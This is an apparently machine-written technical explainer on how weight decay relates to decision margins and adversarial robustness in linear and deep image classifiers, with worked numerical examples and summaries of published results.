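# Weight decay, margins and adversarial robustness in deep networks

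## What weight decay, margins and adversarial examples are

Weight decay is a training method that shrinks every weight (adjustable number) in a neural network by a small fraction at each training step. Engineers use it mainly to reduce overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify them.

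A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and an attacker has to push an input over the border of its region. In a linear classifier, weight decay can move that border away from the data. Researchers hoped it would do the same in deep networks and so protect them from attack.

### Logits and the cross-entropy loss

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all gives the class probabilities. The cross-entropy loss for an example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class, so it approaches zero as that probability approaches one. Training by gradient descent lowers the average loss. Each step computes the gradient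 of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, with the learning rate controlling how far. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small batch of examples at each step.

A very small classifier will serve as a running example. It has two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B, with the logits

z_A = 2x₁ + x₂ and z_B = −x₁ − 3x₂.

For example, the point (0.2, 0.1) has true class A. Its logits are 0.5 and −0.5, so the probability of A is 0.73 and the cross-entropy is 0.313. The decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 0, where the two logits are equal.

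### Weight decay and the L2 penalty

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, take their definition of weight decay from a paper that Hanson and Pratt published in 1988. With θ for the weights, f for the loss on the current batch and α for the learning rate, the update is

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ).

The number λ is the fraction of each weight that disappears per step. An L2 penalty looks like a different thing. It leaves the update rule alone and adds a term (λ′/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of all squared weights. But the gradient of that term is λ′θ, so a step of plain gradient descent on the penalized loss is

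θ ← θ − α∇f(θ) − αλ′θ = (1 − αλ′)θ − α∇f(θ),

which is the weight decay update with λ = αλ′. The two methods coincide step for step. Anyone who changes the learning rate, though, also changes how fast the penalty shrinks the weights, and has to adjust λ′ to compensate.

Most large networks now train with adaptive optimizers, for which an L2 penalty and weight decay are not equivalent. Adam, the best known of these optimizers, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient is divided too. Suppose two weights both equal 1, but one typically has gradients of size 10 and the other has gradients of size 0.1. A small L2 penalty then pulls the second weight toward zero about a hundred times as hard as the first. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of λ′ fixes this. If the matrix M represents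 the optimizer's rescaling, the penalty contributes αλ′Mθ to the step and weight decay contributes λθ. These agree for every θ only if M multiplies all weights by the same number, and an adaptive optimizer's M does not.

Loshchilov and Hutter's remedy, AdamW, takes the decay out of the loss and applies it directly to the weights, an approach called decoupled weight decay. They trained a 26-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Adam's best results with the L2 penalty were about as good as those without it, while AdamW cut the test error by 15% in relative terms. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, says the equivalence between the L2 penalty and weight decay also does not hold for SGD with momentum, which carries past gradients forward into later steps. The practical harm seems smaller there, since Loshchilov and Hutter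 found that the L2 penalty does regularize under momentum but has to be tuned together with the learning rate.

Values of λ from different papers can be compared only if one knows the convention each paper uses. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, write the penalty as (λ/2)‖w‖². Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, describe theirs as λ times the squared norm, without the half, which, taken literally, doubles the decay at the same λ. Other differences can be much larger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as typical for training language models with AdamW, in a convention that multiplies the decay by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0003, each step then removes 0.003% of a weight. In the 1988 form above, λ = 0.1 would remove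 10% of each weight at every step.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by its L2 norm, that would make a network choose a given wrong class while all pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. They found such changes for every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one illustration, an image classifier labels a column of altered photographs as ostriches.

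Later work mostly fixes a perturbation limit ε in advance. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an input z as adversarial for a correctly classified image x if z is within distance ε of x, is a valid image, and the network assigns it a different class. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the change. An L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value but allows every value to change by that much at once. Two common settings for CIFAR-10 are L∞ with ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps, and L2 with ε = 0.5. These are not equally severe, because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74.

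The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step,

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss),

moving every input number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the running example the loss rises when 3x₁ + 4x₂ falls, so both coordinates go down. With ε = 0.1 the point lands on (0.1, 0) and is still in class A. With ε = 0.15 it lands on (0.05, −0.05), where 3x₁ + 4x₂ = −0.05, and the prediction is B.

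For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM is the strongest attack that an L∞ limit permits. It lowers the gap between the logits by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the boundary's weights, which is 7ε here. This drop is small with two inputs but grows with the number of inputs. If there are n inputs and the weights have average absolute value m, the gap falls by εmn, and even a small image can have thousands of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their one-step attack with ε = 0.25 gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

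Because deep networks are not linear, a single gradient step may fail to find an adversarial example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, moves the point back to the nearest permitted one. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will hardly do better than PGD.

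Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. It can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. One reason attacks fail is that the logits are very large. The probability of the true class is then so close to one that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. On the released model, the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate and PGD achieved little. Dividing all logits by a constant changed no predictions, but it gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. A network trained without weight decay tends to have larger logits, so a comparison that uses only PGD may overstate its robustness.

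Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third searches for a minimal perturbation, and the fourth uses no gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models.

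Standard training uses only unmodified examples. Adversarial training replaces some or all of them with inputs perturbed to raise the loss as far as the limit allows. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as a two-level problem: find the weights that minimize the average of the maximum loss over all permitted perturbations. PGD approximates the inner maximum at every training step, so the method requires a lot of computation. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks at 8/255. Among the 98 models examined in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) from the list for the same dataset and limit, the most robust has 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Weight decay can be used with either kind of training. Ghiasi and colleagues, for instance, add the penalty to the adversarial loss.

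### Four kinds of margin

The word "margin" has several meanings in this literature, and much of the confusion about weight decay comes from sliding between them.

The **logit margin** of an example is the logit of its true class minus the largest other logit. It is positive when the prediction is right. For the point (0.2, 0.1), the margin is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.

The **input margin** is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the network classifies differently, so an attacker must move the input at least that far. For a linear boundary, the L2 distance is the logit margin divided by the Euclidean length of the boundary's weights. Here that is 1/√(3² + 4²) = 0.2, and the nearest boundary point is (0.08, −0.06). The L∞ distance is the logit margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 1/7 ≈ 0.143, so the attack with ε = 0.1 failed and the one with ε = 0.15 succeeded.

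The input margin is harder to compute in a deep network, so the **effective margin** is used as an estimate. It is the logit margin divided by the norm of that margin's gradient with respect to the input. A network built from ReLUs (units that keep positive numbers and set negative ones to zero) is linear in a small neighbourhood of almost every input. There, each logit's gradient with respect to the input acts as its weight vector, and the length of this vector is the effective weight norm. Liu and Chan, who measured effective margins in trained networks, call the effective margin the actual distance to the boundary. That is true only if the nearest boundary point lies in the same linear piece as the input. Otherwise the effective margin is a first-order estimate, and the true distance may be much shorter.

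The **normalized margin** is defined for homogeneous networks, whose output is multiplied by c to the power L when all weights are multiplied by a positive number c. ReLU networks with L layers and no bias terms are an example. Doubling every weight in such a network with three layers multiplies all its logits by eight but changes no prediction. The normalized margin removes this arbitrary factor by dividing the smallest logit margin on the training set by the L-th power of the norm of all weights. The running example has L = 1 and weights 2, 1, −1 and −3, with norm √15. If (0.2, 0.1) is the only training point, the normalized margin is 1/√15 = 0.258, while the input margin was 0.2. The normalized margin compares logits with the size of the weights and is not a distance in the space of images.

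### Weight norms and the Lipschitz constant

Three more quantities connect the size of a network's weights to its sensitivity. The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Weight decay penalizes the square of this norm, at least under plain gradient descent, but with other optimizers it can end up limiting a different norm. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs.

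The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm; in the example they are 3.62 and 3.87. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) derives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network by composing its layers. The bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. According to *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024), no L2 perturbation shorter than the logit margin divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant can change the prediction. The running example has a single layer, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm, 3.62, and the guaranteed radius is 0.195, just under the true distance of 0.2.

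Weight decay affects both the numerator and the denominator of the guarantee. Smaller weights have a smaller Frobenius norm, which lowers the upper bound on the spectral norms and therefore on the Lipschitz constant, the denominator. But the logit margin, the numerator, depends on the same weights, so the effect on the Lipschitz constant alone doesn't show that weight decay improves the guarantee.

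### Doubling the weights

We multiply all four weights of the example by the same factor and keep the point fixed. The penalty here is (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 0.01.

| Weights multiplied by | Logit margin | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Cross-entropy plus penalty | Input margin (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.019 | 0.493 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.075 | 0.388 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.300 | 0.427 | 0.2 |
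| 4 | 4 | 0.018 | 1.200 | 1.218 | 0.2 |

Doubling the weights doubles the logit margin and cuts the cross-entropy by more than half. The boundary, now written 6x₁ + 8x₂ = 0, is the same line as before, so the attacker still has to cover a distance of 0.2. Once an example is on the correct side, training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights without making the example any safer. Liu and Chan consider this a basic defect of using cross-entropy to achieve robustness.

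The penalty stops the weights from growing. With λ = 0.01, the original weights give the lowest sum of loss and penalty among these four rows. But shrinking the weights leaves the distance in the last column unchanged, just as growing them did. The distance changes only if the boundary turns or shifts. Among lines through the origin, the one farthest from (0.2, 0.1) is perpendicular to the direction of that point, at a distance of 0.224 instead of 0.2. Can a penalty on the size of the weights turn the boundary this way, in a network of one layer or fifty, and so increase the distance an attacker must move the input?

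## How weight decay moves the boundary of a linear classifier

A penalty on the size of a linear classifier's weights can rotate its decision boundary. Shrinking the weights changes how much each training example counts in the loss, and training then settles on a different boundary. Without this change in the loss, shrinking the weights would leave the boundary where it was. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) derives the effect step by step.

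### The weight norm rescales the loss

With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, so a single weight vector w and a constant b describe the whole classifier. Its score is

s(x) = w·x + b,

and the boundary lies where the score is zero. In the running example w = (3, 4) and b = 0. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, positive on the side of class A and negative on the side of class B. Then

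s(x) = ‖w‖ d(x).

If y is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, the logit margin is ‖w‖ · y d(x). Training minimizes the average of f(‖w‖ · y d(x)), where f(z) is the loss at margin z. Logistic regression, the linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, uses f(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)). A support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, f(z) = max(1 − z, 0), which falls linearly to zero at a margin of 1 and stays zero for larger margins.

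The distances y d(x) depend only on where the boundary is, and ‖w‖ multiplies all of them. Both loss curves have a sloping part, where moving an example farther from the boundary lowers the loss, and a flat part, where doing so barely changes it. For a given boundary, the weight norm determines which part each example falls on.

Suppose two examples each lie 0.2 from the boundary, one on the correct side and one on the wrong side. With ‖w‖ = 100, their margins are 20 and −20. The cross-entropy falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^z) as the margin z grows. This rate is about two billionths for the correct example and almost exactly 1 for the misclassified one, so the correct example has practically no effect on training. With ‖w‖ = 0.5, the margins are 0.1 and −0.1 and the rates are 0.475 and 0.525, so the two examples affect training almost equally.

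Tanay and Griffin took both cases to their limits. When ‖w‖ is large, the average loss is approximately

‖w‖ · d_err,

where d_err, the error distance, is the average distance by which training examples are misclassified, with correct ones counted as zero. When ‖w‖ is small, the average loss is approximately

α − β‖w‖ · d_adv,

where d_adv, the adversarial distance, is the mean of y d(x) over the whole training set. The constants α and β are both 1 for the hinge loss, and ln 2 and ½ for the cross-entropy. A weak penalty lets ‖w‖ grow, and training minimizes the error distance. A strong penalty keeps ‖w‖ small, and training maximizes the mean distance to the boundary.

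### The tilting angle

The mean distance has a simple geometric form. Suppose the two classes have equally many training examples, with means (centroids) i and j. The constant b then cancels, leaving

d_adv = ½‖j − i‖ cos θ,

where θ, the tilting angle, is the angle between w and the line joining the centroids. The data fix ‖j − i‖, so the mean distance depends on the angle alone. It is largest at θ = 0, where the boundary is parallel to that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. It approaches zero as θ approaches 90°.

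Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting to noisy examples. Suppose class A has nine training points at (1, 0) and a stray one at (−0.1, 0.1), and class B mirrors it, with nine points at (−1, 0) and a stray one at (0.1, −0.1). Under a strong penalty, an SVM's boundary is almost exactly the vertical axis. The eighteen ordinary points are at a distance of 1 from it, and the two stray points are on the wrong side by 0.1. The mean distance is 0.89, counting the misclassified points' distances as negative. As the penalty approaches zero, w turns to the direction (1, 11), a tilt of 84°. All twenty points are then on the correct side, but each is only 0.09 from the boundary.

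This second boundary has the largest possible minimum distance to the training points, so it is a maximum-margin classifier in the usual sense. Which boundary is more robust depends on how far the attacker can move each point. With an L2 limit of 0.05, the tilted boundary protects all twenty points and the upright one protects eighteen. With a limit of 0.5, the upright boundary still protects eighteen, but the tilted one protects none.

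In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) had found the same thing in artificial images of 100 × 100 pixels. The left half of each image was noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM with a suitable penalty tilted by about 3° and misclassified 2.2% of the training images. Without a penalty, it fitted every training image but tilted by about 87°, and barely visible changes could fool it.

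### Support vector machines on MNIST

In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on every pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 images per class. They wrote the penalty as λ‖w‖², without the factor of ½, and trained 81 models per pair, with λ spaced evenly on a log scale from 0.1 to 10 million. The training error was lowest at small λ, the mean distance to the boundary was greatest at large λ, and the test error was lowest in between. Some weight decay therefore improves both test accuracy and distance, but beyond that point, increasing the distance reduces test accuracy.

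The size of the effect depended on how hard the digits are to separate. Sevens and nines overlap more than zeros and ones, and tilting their boundary helps more. Very strong penalties could ruin the classifier. The mean distance does not depend on b, so under such penalties the loss hardly determines where the boundary sits between the classes. Tanay and Griffin gave this as the reason for the very high error on ones versus eights at λ = 10 million.

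In their 2016 experiment on threes and sevens, the tilt angle rose from about 4° under the strongest of seven penalties to about 83° under the weakest. By the cosine formula, this cut the mean distance to about an eighth. The three weakest penalties brought the training error close to zero while the test error rose.

A boundary can tilt this far with little effect on accuracy if the images barely vary along the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case with normally distributed data whose variance along one direction is a millionth of its variance along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° toward the low-variance direction changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the inputs. The tilt would hardly change ordinary test error, but an attacker could exploit it.

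This account is an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' view that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and retrained. The L2 length of the change needed to fool the SVM on 99% of test images rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the image width, so the change per pixel stayed about the same and looked no smaller to a person.

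They also found that the L2 penalty prevented extreme tilting only when the classifier worked directly on pixel values. After they normalized each pixel separately, a penalty chosen for the best accuracy gave a test error of 1.2%, slightly better than before, but an angle of about 86°. After whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, the angle was 90° to two digits, and a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool the classifier. Rescaling let the classifier use low-variance directions with smaller weights, so the penalty did less to discourage their use. In a deep network, every layer after the first receives learned features instead of pixels, so a penalty on its weights may not correspond to distance in the image.

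### Regularization as robust optimization

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact link between a norm penalty and protection against perturbed data. Suppose no linear boundary separates the m training examples perfectly. An adversary may move each example xᵢ by some δᵢ, provided the lengths of all the moves add up to no more than c. Minimizing the worst total hinge loss that this adversary can cause is equivalent to minimizing

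c‖w‖ + Σ max(1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), 0),

the ordinary hinge loss plus a norm penalty.

The proof starts with a misclassified example, which every boundary has because the data are not separable. That example is on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so the adversary can add exactly c‖w‖ to the loss by using the whole budget on it. Spreading the budget over several examples cannot add more, since the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls. The penalty here is the norm, not its square, but for this convex problem the two forms give the same classifiers once the coefficient is adjusted.

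The adversary in this theorem is weaker than the usual attacker, who can move every image by up to ε. With 6,000 training images and ε = 0.1, the usual attacker's moves could add up to 600. Such an attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖, but it raises the hinge loss by that full amount only for examples whose margin is already 1 or less. A norm penalty of mε‖w‖ therefore matches the attack exactly only if every example has such a margin, which is the small-‖w‖ regime of Tanay and Griffin. Otherwise the penalty overstates the increase in loss. The theorem is also weaker for separable data, because the penalized loss is then only an upper bound on the worst case. This matters for networks large enough to fit all their training data.

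*Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) gives several similar equivalences for regression. For example, least squares with an L2 penalty is the same as minimizing the error under the worst change to the data matrix within a fixed Frobenius norm, provided neither the error nor the penalty is squared.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

In Xu and colleagues' theorem, the norm in the penalty is dual to the norm that measures the adversary's perturbations. The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations δ of length 1. An L2 attacker does best by moving along w, which changes the score by ε times the L2 norm of w. An L∞ attacker does best with FGSM, which changes it by ε times the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. For w = (3, 4), these changes are 5ε and 7ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the general rule from Hölder's inequality.

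An L2 penalty therefore matches L2 attacks, and an L1 penalty matches L∞ attacks. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) bounds the robust error of linear classifiers on new data and also identifies the dual norm as a natural choice. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculated the exact error of adversarially trained linear classifiers in the limit where the number of normally distributed examples and the number of dimensions grow together. Penalizing the dual norm gave significantly better robustness and accuracy than other penalties. The choice of penalty mattered more as perturbations grew, particularly when data were scarce.

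Weight decay is an L2 penalty, whereas many image benchmarks use L∞ limits. If an attacker changes each of n pixel values by ε, the L2 length of the change is √(nε²) = ε√n. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, √n ≈ 55.4, so a limit of 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 allows an L2 change of up to 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74, the figure given earlier. An L2 limit of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3/255 to every value at once, or a change of 0.5 to a single value.

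An image more than 1.74 from the boundary in L2 distance is safe from every L∞ attack at 8/255. A closer image may or may not be safe, depending on how the weights are distributed. If all 3,072 weights have the same absolute value, an L2 distance of 1.74 corresponds to an L∞ distance of 8/255. If only one weight is nonzero, the two distances are equal. For a given sum of absolute weights, the L2 penalty is smallest when the weights are evenly spread, which is also the worst case for L∞ robustness at a given L2 distance.

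### Shifting the distances and rescaling them

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, used the same geometry to compare the two methods. The worst L2 perturbation of length ε moves an example straight toward the boundary. Adversarial training therefore replaces the margin ‖w‖ · y d(x) with

‖w‖ · (y d(x) − ε).

It shifts all the distances by ε, while weight decay rescales them by reducing ‖w‖.

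Shifting the distance and rescaling the weights can have the same effect on a single example. In the running example, shifting the distance from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the margin from 1 to 0.5, and so does halving the weights. But if a second point is 0.05 from the boundary on the correct side, shifting its distance by 0.1 gives it a margin of −0.25, so training treats it as misclassified. Halving the weights gives it a margin of 0.125, because rescaling, however strong, never moves an example to the wrong side.

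Galloway and colleagues concluded that weight decay is the sounder method because too much of it causes underfitting, whereas too large an ε in adversarial training puts all the data on the wrong side of the boundary and makes training unstable. In their experiments on MNIST threes and sevens, training failed at ε = 0.5. This argument is about stability and does not show that weight decay gives more protection at an ε where both methods work.

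When perturbations are limited to an L∞ norm of ε, adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this term resembles an L1 penalty but sits inside the loss, where it can fade once the classifier is confident enough to reach the flat part of the loss curve. An L1 penalty added outside the loss never fades, so they considered it more pessimistic. Galloway and colleagues replied that the term fades only when predictions are confident and correct, which is possible only for small ε. They did not observe the fading at ε = 0.25.

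### Threes and sevens

Galloway and colleagues revisited Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression on MNIST threes and sevens. The original model misclassified 1.6% of clean test images and 99% of images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25. FGSM is the strongest L∞ attack on a linear classifier, so no other L∞ attack with the same ε could raise the 99% error rate.

Galloway and colleagues started their main model from the weight vector of the nearest-centroid classifier, which is the average three minus the average seven. They then trained it for 10,000 steps with an L2 penalty. They also trained models from random weights for 50,000 steps.

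| Model | Clean error | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' baseline | 1.6% | 99% |
| Class-mean weights, no further training | about 5.2% | about 60% |
| Class-mean weights, then L2 decay, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| L2 decay from random weights, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 decay from random weights, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| L1 decay, λ = 32 | not given | 25% |
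| FGSM training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

The class-mean weights account for almost all of the drop from 99% to 59% before any training, so the drop alone is not evidence for weight decay. The run from random weights is the better test. In that run, L2 decay reached 64%, close to the class-mean result, as the theory of the tilting angle predicts, but it also raised clean error to about two and a half times that of the baseline.

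The attack that left an error of 59% is severe. On 784 pixels, ε = 0.25 allows an L2 change of up to 7, well above the 4.6 that fooled Tanay and Griffin's SVM on 99% of images of the same two digits. Galloway and colleagues found some of the altered digits ambiguous even to people.

At the same λ and about the same clean error, L1 decay did much better than L2 decay against this L∞ attack, in line with the dual-norm rule. FGSM training did better still at that clean error. But Galloway and colleagues preferred L2 decay, because both L1 decay and FGSM training concentrated the weights on a few pixels. Setting about 20 well-chosen pixels to full brightness reduced an FGSM-trained model's accuracy to chance. The model with class-mean weights and L2 decay was reasonably robust to both attacks, and its accuracy fell gradually as the perturbations grew.

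## What weight decay does to the margin of a homogeneous network

Shrinking the weights of a linear classifier by 1% shrinks its logits by 1%. In a deep network, the effect compounds across layers. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. So in a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms or normalization layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the first layer's output by c, the second layer's by c² and the logits by c^L. Shrinking every weight in a 20-layer network of this kind by 1% shrinks the logits by about 18%, since 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

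All logits shrink by the same factor, so the predictions stay the same, but the probabilities move closer together. Galloway and colleagues describe c^L as a temperature for the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. If a two-class network classifies an example correctly with a logit margin of 5, the 18% cut lowers the margin to 4.09 and raises the probability of the wrong class from 0.67% to 1.65%. That probability is the rate at which the cross-entropy falls as the margin grows, so the example has about two and a half times as much influence on training as before. In a one-layer network, the same 1% decay would raise its influence by only 5%.

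The exponent also lets the logits of a deep network grow with little increase in the L2 penalty. Doubling the logits requires multiplying each weight by 2^(1/L), which multiplies the penalty by 2^(2/L). The penalty quadruples in a one-layer network, doubles in a two-layer network, and rises by only 7% in a 20-layer network.

As in the linear case, the boundary moves only if the weight vector changes direction. The normalized margin depends only on this direction, and the main theorems about weight decay in deep networks apply to the normalized margin.

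### The limit of very weak decay

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, studied the global minimizer, the weights that give the lowest possible sum of cross-entropy and the penalty λ‖w‖² (written without the factor of ½). Suppose the network can classify every training example correctly, and let γ* be the largest normalized margin that any weights achieve. They proved that the normalized margin of the global minimizer approaches γ* as λ approaches zero. This holds for homogeneous networks of any depth and width.

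The first of the proof's two steps shows that the norm ρ of the minimizer's weights grows without limit as λ approaches zero. If ρ stayed bounded, the logits would too, and the cross-entropy could not fall below some positive number. But scaling up the weights with margin γ* makes the cross-entropy as small as one likes, and a small enough λ keeps the penalty small as well. The scaled weights would then have a lower total loss than the minimizer, which is a contradiction.

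The second step compares the minimizer, whose normalized margin is γ_λ, with the maximum-margin weights scaled to the same norm ρ. The two penalties are equal, so the minimizer's cross-entropy cannot be the higher one. With n training examples and k classes, the maximum-margin network has a cross-entropy of at most (k − 1)e^(−γ*ρ^L). The minimizer's cross-entropy is at least about (1/n)e^(−γ_λρ^L), because the example with the smallest margin contributes that much by itself. Taking logarithms gives, approximately,

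γ*ρ^L − γ_λρ^L ≤ ln(n(k − 1)).

The left side is the difference between the two networks' smallest logit margins. It stays below a fixed number while ρ^L grows without limit, so dividing by ρ^L shows that γ_λ approaches γ*.

Wei and colleagues adapted this argument from *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, in which Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved the result for linear classifiers. The proof requires the loss to vanish fast enough that, for every positive ε, the loss at a margin of (1 − ε)t divided by the loss at t grows without limit as t increases. Cross-entropy meets this condition, as does the hinge loss, which reaches exactly zero at a margin of 1. A loss that falls like 1/t vanishes too slowly.

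Rosset and colleagues were unsure whether the limiting classifier is a good one, and wrote that statistical intuition favours models with more regularization. The twenty-point example in the previous section gives a reason for doubt, since vanishing decay led to the tilted boundary that passed close to every point. The theorem of Wei and colleagues extends the weak-penalty result to deep networks, so it does not show that these networks gain the protection Tanay and Griffin found under strong penalties.

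### What a λ of practical size changes

Wei and colleagues give a rough formula for the penalized loss of a network with normalized margin γ, ignoring constants such as the number of examples:

e^(−γρ^L) + λρ².

For two layers, setting the derivative with respect to ρ² to zero gives a logit margin of γρ² = ln(γ/λ), so dividing λ by ten adds only 2.3 to the logit margin. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.0005, a common order of magnitude for λ, the logit margin is 7.6.

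This is far from the limit in the theorem. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so ln(n(k − 1)) is about 13. If a minimizer's smallest logit margin is 7.6, another network of the same norm could have a margin as large as 20.6, so the inequality guarantees the minimizer only 37% of the largest normalized margin. A 90% guarantee would require a logit margin of about 117 and, by the rough formula, a λ of around 10⁻⁵¹. The true margin may be much better than the guarantee, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this at ordinary values of λ.

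Training also rarely finds the exact minimizer. Wei and colleagues proved a version of the result for weights whose penalized loss is within a factor α of the minimum, where α is at most 2. If λ is small enough, such weights have a normalized margin of at least γ*/(10α^(L/2)). For a two-layer network on CIFAR-10, their condition requires λ to be no more than about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ times γ*. The guarantee weakens with depth: with α = 1.1, it is about γ*/11 for two layers and γ*/26 for twenty.

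What a practical λ does is keep many training examples involved. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the pull of the penalty balances the pull of the examples. In the two-class case,

2λw = (1/n) Σ pᵢ∇qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the logit margin of example i, ∇qᵢ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(qᵢ)) is the probability of the wrong class. Suppose two examples have margins of 7 and 9. The first has about seven times the weight of the second in this sum. If the weights grow until the margins are 70 and 90, the ratio is about 485 million, and only the first example matters. As in the linear case, stronger decay gives more of the data a say in where the boundary lies.

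Weight decay does not necessarily affect a deep network's decision boundary as it does a linear one. However, Liu and Chan measured larger effective margins on CIFAR-10 at larger λ, and accuracy fell steeply at the strongest setting.

### Training with no decay at all

Even without a penalty, gradient descent tends toward large normalized margins. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved this for gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their result applies once the training loss is low enough to ensure that the network classifies every training example correctly. It covers ReLU networks without biases, but their version for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLUs.

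The normalized margin itself can go up and down during training, so Lyu and Li worked with a smoothed version. For the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins, it is

ln(1/𝓛)/ρ^L, with 𝓛 = Σ e^(−qᵢ).

The smoothed margin is at most the normalized margin and is smaller by no more than ln(n)/ρ^L. Lyu and Li proved that it does not decrease. The weights' movement has two parts, growth along their current direction and rotation. Growth multiplies all logit margins by the same factor, which cannot lower the smoothed margin. Rotation leaves ρ unchanged and lowers the loss, because gradient flow moves downhill. A lower loss at the same norm means a larger smoothed margin, so the smoothed margin rises whenever the weights change direction.

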